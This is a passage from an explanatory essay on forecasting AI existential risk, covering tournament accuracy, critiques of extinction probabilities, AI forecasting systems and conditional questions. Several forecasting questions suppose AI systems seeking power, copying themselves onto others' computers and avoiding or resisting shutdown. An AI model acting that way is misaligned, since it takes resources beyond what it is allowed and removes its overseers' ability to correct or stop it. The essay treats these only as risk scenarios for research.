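Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more mundane reasons. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten the details. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another commenter noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity.

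### How the early forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 tournament questions with known answers by mid-2025, which covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even if skill on these questions carried over perfectly to forecasts for 2100, these scores would give almost no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

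Despite the near tie, the two groups differed greatly on AI. Both underestimated its progress, but superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the contest's gold-medal standard in July 2025. The benchmarks are MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

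| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, where superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. An overall accuracy score is therefore little help in deciding whom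 to believe on AI.

Individual forecasters failed to beat either the no-change algorithm or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was enough for weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. These results are a problem for anyone who wants to trust the best scorer, because a rule that always predicts no change gives human extinction a probability of zero, and its record was at least as good as a typical superforecaster's. Nobody would accept its forecast for 2100, because it succeeds by assuming that unprecedented things don't happen, which is the point in dispute. A good record is therefore evidence about a new question only to the extent that the reasons for past success also apply to it.

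The institute compared participants' accuracy with their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A consistent correlation in either direction would have been some guide to whether to trust the more worried or the less worried forecasters.

### What 38 questions can show

A correlation near zero is weak evidence that no relationship exists. With 169 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.08, so chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions also depend a good deal on luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker. If luck accounted for two-thirds of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as about 0.14, too small to detect. One commenter on the tournament's results named several forecasters with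 excellent records, including the Samotsvety group and the Metaculus community, who give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that a handful of examples chosen after the fact proves little.

The four AI results are more informative. If we treat each group's forecast as a single person's and start with equal trust in the two groups' understanding of AI progress, each result should shift that trust by the ratio in the table's last column. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four may have happened because language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected. Counted as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

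Either way, they concern the speed of AI progress. A forecast of extinction also depends on what happens once powerful AI exists. A survey that participants took after the tournament helps to roughly separate the two parts. It asked them to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. When both groups assume such AI is coming, the gap between them shrinks only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of their disagreement is about what would happen after it arrives, which no benchmark score has tested.

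A short-run question can help decide between two views only if people who hold them give different forecasts. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Asking more questions on which they agree wouldn't show which side is right. Waiting for the long-run questions to resolve doesn't help much either. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% probability to no AI catastrophe by 2030, and experts gave 99.65%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1. It would be more useful to know whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, though a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

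More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030, which will show whether forecasters who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to identify the forecasters who were most accurate about AI and examine their beliefs on other topics, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Researchers would then not have to use accuracy on subjects like bond yields to judge how well someone forecasts AI, but they would still have to assume that accuracy on AI benchmarks carries over to catastrophe.

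### The case against using the probabilities at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a much stronger conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that governments should give estimates of extinction from AI no weight. In their view, a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they can examine, and a forecaster's estimate doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasting as research or for private decisions.

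They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no comparable set of events. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining thousands of observed small impacts with physics that relates an asteroid's size to how often one hits and how much damage it would do. There is no equivalent theory for AI. The third is subjective judgment, and the judgments in the tournament varied enormously. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, while three-quarters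 of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

A track record could in principle show whose judgment to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does for extinction from AI. They imagine a forecaster who is excellent at calling elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would become more worried about aliens, and they think extinction from AI is about as far as an alien landing from the questions on which forecasters have proved themselves.

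Narayanan and Kapoor also compare two hypothetical forecasters. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Forecaster G knows them too but never gives a forecast below 1%. They estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that F is better under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating tiny risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

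These figures are so large because F and G forecast different events, so that differences in difficulty swamp the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, the difficulty mostly cancels out. Let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. On a random question, F's expected lead under the Brier score is about ε³/3, and the variance of the gap between their scores is about ε⁴/3. Under the log score, the lead and the variance are both about ε²/4. Applying the rule *n* = 4*s*²/*d*² for a lead of two standard errors gives

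Brier score: *n* ≈ 12/ε² = 120,000 questions

log score: *n* ≈ 16/ε² = 160,000 questions.

Only one question in a hundred concerns an event below 1%, and F and G give identical answers to all the others. An organiser who asked only about such rare events would need about 1,200 questions under the Brier score, or 1,600 under the log score, to tell them apart. That is still more than any tournament has asked, so it would be difficult but possible. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Someone who gives 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance should expect three of them to happen in 300 independent questions. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be about 5%.

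The statistical argument therefore does not hold in general, but the aliens example still does. A forecaster could be well calibrated on 1,600 rare events, such as dam failures and sudden deaths of heads of state, and still exaggerate the risk from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors are overestimates. One reason they give is that the log score imposes an infinite penalty when an event given zero probability happens, which they say makes it rational for an unsure forecaster to report the top of their range. But a proper scoring rule doesn't make that rational. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a note. Someone using the cost–loss rule also needs that average. Their other reason is that people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers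 or forecasters. This is more convincing for the tournament's experts than for its superforecasters, few of whom had been to an effective altruism meetup.

They also say that anyone who does use the estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because past research found that forecasting specialists outperform subject experts. But they reject this inference from short-run records elsewhere in the essay. The accuracy study, published a year later, weakened it further by finding that the two groups were equally accurate overall and that the experts were more accurate on AI.

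The most effective reply to the essay's conclusion came from a reader who pointed out that an uncertain risk could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies would raise it. They recommend policies that work across a range of possible risks and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Choosing the range requires a judgment about which risks are plausible, and leaving that judgment unstated doesn't make it more reliable. The essay makes a better case for requiring reasons than for rejecting numerical estimates. A government told that the risk is 3% should ask what the figure depends on, because it can't learn that from the forecaster's track record.

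Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, since these events are less exceptional than catastrophes and a record of predicting them is evidence of skill. They warn that many milestones are easy to score because they mean little. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

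### AI systems as forecasters

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best humans on questions that resolve within months. These systems usually consist of a language model and software that guides it through searching for information, making several forecasts and combining them. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters.

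That comparison depends on the institute's adjustment for question difficulty, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the latest models. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. It also questions how much independent forecasting the AI systems do. Half of the benchmark comes from prediction platforms, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market price supplied with the question, though the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On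 those questions, an AI system that matches the superforecasters is about as accurate as the market price it was given.

Metaculus runs a cleaner test. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the humans' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question for each season. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

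| Season | Bot team's score against the human team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gaps in 2026 are too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. Kapoor and Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The results so far are compatible with that prediction.

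Good short-run results are strong evidence of skill at a particular kind of task. The spring questions resolved between January and May 2026, and typical ones were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks the systems' great advantage is that they can do a week of human research in half an hour and base almost every step on historical frequencies. There are no historical frequencies for extinction from AI, so the advantage should be much smaller there.

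Some habits that raise a system's scores on short-run questions could mislead it about catastrophe. Metaculus's prompt for its own bots includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for a question about the next three months, as the success of the no-change algorithm showed. Over 75 years of rapid technological change, it may lead to a low estimate regardless of the evidence. Copying market prices would be worse, since a market on extinction should trade near zero whatever the risk.

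Training has a similar problem. A developer can teach a model to give good probabilities for floods or bank failures by rewarding it according to a proper scoring rule, because some of those events happen. But every question about human extinction that a developer can score will have resolved no. A model trained on enough of these questions would learn to answer zero, and its growing accuracy on them would not be evidence of how large the risk is.

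People who admire AI forecasting systems already discount them on unfamiliar questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. The answers were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement has put much money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He admitted that this was "a bad look". It may still have been reasonable, since he had noted that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI better than superforecasters. But he had no independent way to check whether he was recognising a limit of the systems or dismissing an unwelcome answer. A government that received a forecast of extinction would have the same problem.

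No human tournament has established whether forecasters can tell a probability of 1% from one of 0.1%, but AI systems could make it affordable to test whether they can. Few people would answer 1,600 questions about rare events, but Alexander paid $8 for a forecast from one such system, and at that price 1,600 forecasts would cost about $13,000. Organisers would still have to find that many independent events with probabilities below 1% and wait for the outcomes. A system that passed would have met the premise about small probabilities, but the premises about AI and about long time spans would remain untested.

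## Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, for example, how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100 if an AI system has killed a million people by 2050. People alive today may not live to see which forecast of extinction by 2100 was right, but forecasters can already say which earlier events would change their minds. Researchers use conditional questions to connect a distant outcome to events that will resolve sooner, and to find out which of those events are worth forecasting.

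### How a conditional forecast gets its score

Metaculus calls the condition the parent question and the outcome the child question. In the example from *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions*, the parent is whether SpaceX reaches orbit and the child is when people reach Mars. Forecasters answer the child question twice, once assuming the parent resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no. Organisers normally void the answer whose assumption turned out false and score the other when the child resolves. In a prediction market, voiding means returning the traders' money.

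Voiding keeps the incentive to be honest. Let *c* be the chance that the condition is met, *q* the probability the forecaster believes the outcome would then have, and *p* the probability they report. The expected Brier penalty is

*c* × [(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)],

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The stakes shrink along with *c*, however. The average reward of 10 cents for correcting a forecast from 0.01% to 1%, at $1,000 per point of Brier score, falls to 1 cent if the question has only a 10% chance of counting.

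The argument also holds only if forecasts don't influence whether the condition is met. Suppose a government will pass an AI law only if forecasters think it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A forecaster who dislikes the law can say that it would raise the risk to 50%. If the government believes this and drops the law, the organisers void the forecast, and the exaggeration doesn't hurt the forecaster's score.

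Conditional forecasts must also fit together with ordinary ones. If *u* is the overall probability of extinction, *u*₁ the probability if the event happens and *u*₀ the probability if it doesn't, then

*u* = *cu*₁ + (1 − *c*)*u*₀.

Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and another event a 10% chance can't consistently give extinction more than a 10% chance if that event happens. McCaslin and colleagues found that even practised forecasters often broke this rule at first, and their survey software asked people to revise inconsistent answers.

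### What an answer would be worth

The value of information is how much learning one answer is expected to change, and so improve, a forecast of another question. McCaslin and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in statistics. For an updated probability *a* and an earlier probability *b*, it is

*D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

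This equals the expected improvement in log score from replacing *b* with *a*, if *a* is right. The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

*c* × *D*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*u*₀, *u*).

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and some event a 10% chance, and would raise the chance of extinction to 5% if the event happened. By the consistency rule, the chance of extinction without the event is then (0.01 − 0.1 × 0.05)/0.9, or 0.56%. The divergence is 0.0413 if the event happens and 0.0012 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.1 × 0.0413 + 0.9 × 0.0012 = 0.0052.

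That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the largest improvement any answer could give. An oracle that revealed whether extinction will happen would improve the expected log score by −0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99, or 0.056. The event therefore carries about 9.3% of the maximum possible information.

The same calculation works with the Brier score. The value of an answer is then the expected squared change in the forecast, and its maximum is *u*(1 − *u*). The table compares three events for a forecaster who starts at 1%.

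| Chance of the event | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it doesn't | Share of maximum, log score | Share of maximum, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.91% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

Under the log score, the best question is about a fairly likely event that would multiply the risk by five. Under the Brier score, it is about a very unlikely event that would make catastrophe almost certain. The choice of scoring rule therefore affects which questions look worth asking, as well as which forecasters look accurate.

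A high value of information doesn't guarantee that an answer matters to a decision. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model forbids advanced AI if the risk of extinction exceeds 0.28%. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1% would move to 5% after learning that the first event in the table had happened, or to 0.56% after learning that it hadn't, and the planner would forbid the AI in both cases. Someone with a threshold of 3% would forbid it only if the event had happened, so they would find the answer very useful.

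### Writing questions from interviews

McCaslin and colleagues tried to improve forecasting questions, which most forecasting research has taken as given while trying to improve the answers. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Of these, 21 were experts on AI or existential risk and three were superforecasters. Interviewees gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that would raise it a great deal if they happened, first by about 2030 and then by two later dates. The events had to be at least 10% likely, and anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions would receive $1,000. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and ends in a probability of extinction.

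A team of question writers turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick answers, along with guesses from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose questions for a longer survey, in which the superforecasters had about 20 minutes per question. Eleven experts answered random selections of the same questions. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 16.8%.

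The researchers also asked the superforecasters about ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market site. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = .025). Two popular questions, one about AI movies and one about language models playing chess, had an informativeness of zero to two decimal places. For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the evidence for a difference was weaker (*p* = .10).

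The table gives the highest-ranked questions for each group, in the study's condensed wording, with the average share of the maximum possible information.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems cause over a million deaths that no human intended, and an expert panel believes the global response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
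| AI systems keep a substantial number of people from their money, voting, moving freely, the internet, or certain housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for example by hoarding resources or copying itself | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts believe extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be feasible at fairly low cost | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
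| Spending on computing is high, experts agree that aligning AI is very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention to safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system both performs well on general tests and shows good signs of alignment | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend. Experts cared much more than superforecasters about whether anyone would achieve this. On average, learning that nobody had built an aligned general AI would multiply the experts' probability of extinction by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took the absence of an aligned general AI as a sign that nobody had built a general AI at all.

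The full wording of the 2030 question about people losing access shows how much detail a resolvable question needs. It can resolve yes in five ways, one of which is that AI systems cut off at least 1% of a country's people from a non-trivial part of their money for a year or more. The question writers note that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over suspected financial crime. An inaccurate fraud detector that kept accounts frozen for long enough could produce a yes that gave little evidence about extinction.

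### How far to trust the rankings

Most of that question's lead comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By the formula above, that answer is worth 25% of the maximum, while the other seven superforecasters' answers averaged about 0.5%. Removing this answer would cut the overall advantage of the near-term interview questions from about ninefold to about sixfold.

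McCaslin and colleagues defend using averages by arguing that one unusual opinion among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is possible, but eight people are too few to distinguish a faction from one person's unusual view. No difference in average value between any two questions was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The finding that questions developed from interviews were more valuable than popular questions is better supported than any ranking of individual questions.

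Even that comparison favours the interviews somewhat, because the same eight superforecasters helped choose the finalists, whereas the platform questions were chosen because they had attracted users. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platforms don't try to find informative questions, so a deliberate search should do better. The filter was also unreliable. It had removed the question about a million deaths, which scored highest of all when the researchers restored it for a later survey. A question they had picked at random from the bottom half came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

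The forecasts may be the weakest part. McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence that people forecast accurately over decades, or that their conditional forecasts are meaningful. In a follow-up, seven superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of yes and no answers to four of the top questions. By then two of them had raised their overall probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers couldn't tell whether recent events or the exercise itself had caused these changes. In the main survey, superforecasters had mostly said that a yes on a 2030 question would multiply the risk by 1 to 1.5.

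The superforecasters' average probability of extinction would be 10.7 times its current level if all four warning events happened, and 0.3 times that level if none did. Taken at face value, these figures imply that at least 70% of the risk the superforecasters see lies in futures where at least one of the four events happens first.

The interview questions also differed in subject matter from the platforms' AI questions. About 48% of the topic labels the researchers gave the platforms' questions concerned faster progress or investment, and only 7% concerned harm from AI. For the interview questions, the figures were 36% and 20%. McCaslin and colleagues infer that a government that mainly tracks capabilities and investment may be watching the less informative signals. The inference is reasonable, though it rests on what a small group expects to find informative.

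### Questions that would narrow a disagreement

A question can matter a great deal to two people without bringing them any closer. The value of discrimination measures how far an answer would narrow a disagreement. If two forecasters give extinction probabilities *a* and *b*, their disagreement is the divergence of *a* from *b* plus the divergence of *b* from *a*, which simplifies to

(*a* − *b*) × [ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*b*/(1 − *b*))].

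An analyst measures the disagreement between two people's current forecasts, between their forecasts if the answer is yes, and between their forecasts if it is no. The analyst then averages the last two measurements, weighting them by a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus that average. It is negative if learning the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

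*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an example in which Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their disagreement, measured as the KL divergence between their forecasts summed in both directions, is 1.63. It would fall to zero if the growth happened and to about 0.01 if it didn't, so finding out would remove 99.3% of it. The drop is this large because Alice and Bob disagree mostly about the next few years. If they disagreed mostly about what follows, no near-term answer could do much to bring them together.

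The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes another use for someone else's conditional questions. A forecaster can borrow the structure of another person's reasoning, put in their own probabilities, and calculate the resulting forecast. This may reveal an event the forecaster had never considered, even if the two people still disagree.

### Eight weeks of sceptics and concerned forecasters

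Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that could narrow the disagreement about AI. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers. A journal version, which Tetlock's *Vita* lists as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

The researchers designed the collaboration to address a complaint that the two sides in the 2022 tournament had hardly talked to each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each sceptic had a video call with a concerned participant in which both had to summarise the other's view. They also suggested events by 2030 that might explain their disagreement. The researchers used about 250 ideas to write 33 questions for quick forecasts and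 four for longer ones, one of which had a deadline of 2070.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI risk. By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain most of the gap.

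One of the best near-term questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

The groups' median answers help explain why the figure is so low. Concerned participants put the probability of a yes at 25%, and sceptics put it at 1%. After a yes, concerned participants' probability of catastrophe would be 25%, and sceptics' would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If each group's medians were one person's answers, a yes would remove about a third of the disagreement, and a no would remove only about 1%. The compromise probability of a yes is about 5%, so the expected reduction in disagreement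 is about 3%.

For any question, the consistency rule also limits the chance a sceptic can give to an answer that would greatly raise their forecast. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would move them to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to one that would move them to 20%. Sceptics who expected to be persuaded would already have raised their forecasts, so a low value of discrimination doesn't show that they are stubborn.

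Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030, whether it would write academic articles and popular apps on its own, and whether governments would require tests before developers release a model. These topics are common in public debate about AI and may matter for other reasons.

Each group's most informative near-term question was about its own peers. The median sceptic would move to 1% if superforecasters as a group changed their minds and to 0.02% if they didn't. The median concerned participant would fall to 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds and rise to 32% if they didn't. A trusted colleague's change of mind is reasonable evidence, but these questions don't identify what would change the colleague's mind. If every member of a group waits for the others, the group may respond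 slowly to evidence that each member would take seriously alone.

The two sides can also answer a shared question differently partly because they picture different events. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial case that only technically meets the wording.

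The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes in that time, including extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. Both groups also thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median date by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for concerned participants and 2450 for sceptics. Much of their dispute about 2100 seems to be about how fast the world changes after powerful AI arrives, and questions that resolve by 2030 can provide little evidence about that.

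### A conditional probability is not the effect of an action

Conditional forecasts can mislead governments that use them to choose policies. Forecasters may give catastrophe a higher probability if a law passes than if it doesn't because legislators may pass the law in response to signs of danger, which would raise the forecast whether or not the law helps. Rosenberg and colleagues say that most of their participants seem to have taken into account everything an event would reveal about the world, and they warn against reading the forecasts as judgments of whether the event would itself be good or bad.

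A made-up example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems show serious warning signs in the next few years, and that a licensing law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40% whether or not they do.

| | Serious warning signs | No serious warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
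| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 6% | 0.6% |
| Risk of catastrophe without it | 10% | 1% |

The law passes in 24% of possible futures, and two-thirds of those have serious warning signs, compared with only about 5% of the futures without the law. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 4.2% if the law passes and 1.5% if it doesn't, so the law appears to almost triple the risk even though it always reduces it.

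More accurate forecasting wouldn't help, because 4.2% and 1.5% are the correct answers to the conditional questions. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting them. The law's effect is the difference between the risk if the government adopted it regardless of the warning signs, 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6% = 1.7%, and the risk if the government never adopted it, 2.8%.

The distortion can also make a policy look too good. On a question that Rosenberg and colleagues labelled "6 month pause", the median concerned participant put the probability of catastrophe at 9% if the pause happened and about 22% if it didn't. A six-month delay alone seems unlikely to remove more than half the risk for the rest of the century. A world that agreed to a pause would probably be more careful about AI in other ways too, and the 9% forecast would include the effect of that extra care.

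One remedy is to make some decisions at random. If a lottery decided whether the law passed, warning signs would be equally common in both cases, and the correct conditional forecasts would be 1.7% with the law and 2.8% without it. A government could use the lottery in only one case out of twenty and score only the forecasts for that case, paying twenty times as much to keep the incentives the same. Forecasters could also no longer block a policy with an exaggerated forecast that would never be scored. This could work for small, frequent decisions, such as which AI products should receive an extra safety review. A legislature is unlikely to decide a major AI law by lottery, and it would learn little from a single draw if it did.

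Organisers can also add the warning signs to the condition. In the example, the forecasts for futures with serious signs are 6% with the law and 10% without it, which is the right comparison. But the question writer has to know which signs influence legislators, and every added condition makes a forecast less likely to be scored. The combination of serious signs and no law has only a 4% chance of occurring.

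Forecasters can instead directly estimate how much the risk would change if the government passed the law for reasons unrelated to the danger. This is closest to what a policymaker needs, and the COVID-19 forecasters in the reciprocal scoring experiment made much the same kind of estimate. But a country either adopts a policy or doesn't, so the result of the other choice stays unknown, and people have to judge the estimate mainly by the reasons behind it.

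An event can be worth monitoring even if it doesn't cause the catastrophe it helps predict, just as a falling barometer helps predict storms without causing them. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately allowed their interviewees to name events that would signal danger without causing it. Conditional trees can help people choose what to monitor, but choosing a policy also requires estimating how much it would reduce the risk.

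### The end of the tree that nobody can score

McCaslin and colleagues posted four of their most informative indicators on Metaculus, with a conditional pair linking each one to extinction. Forecasts of the indicators can be scored as their deadlines pass, but if extinction occurred, no one would be left to score the linked forecasts.

Suppose two forecasters each give an indicator a 10% chance of occurring. One would raise their probability of extinction to 5% if the indicator occurred, and the other would raise it to 0.5%. When the indicator resolves, they get the same score. Even if they forecast a hundred indicators equally well, their scores would give no reason to prefer either forecaster's view of the link to extinction, though they differ on it by a factor of ten.

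Researchers can check whether people change their forecasts as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions resolve. If someone said an event would move their forecast from 1% to 5%, but still says 1% after it happens, they have either learned something else in the meantime or misjudged their own reasoning. Forecasters who update exactly as they said they would may still be wrong about extinction.

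## Proxy indicators and early warnings

Military analysts watch for troop movements and cancelled leave because these tend to come before an attack. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this approach, called indications and warning, to the danger that people lose control of AI systems. A proxy indicator is an event that people can observe sooner than the outcome they care about and use as evidence about it. Organisers can score forecasts of an indicator within a few years. How much those forecasts help in predicting a catastrophe depends on how closely the indicator is connected to it.

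### What makes an event a warning

An event is a warning only if it is likelier on the path to catastrophe than off it. Its likelihood ratio is its probability in futures that end in catastrophe, divided by its probability in futures that don't. By Bayes' rule, seeing the event multiplies the odds of catastrophe by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI agent will copy itself onto a stranger's computers within five years if the future ends in catastrophe, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 5. If the event happens, someone who started with a 1% probability of catastrophe should go from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 5 to 99, or 4.8%. If five years pass without it, the ratio is 0.5/0.9 and their probability should fall to 0.56%. An event that is equally likely in both kinds of future has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change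 anyone's estimate, even if it is frightening.

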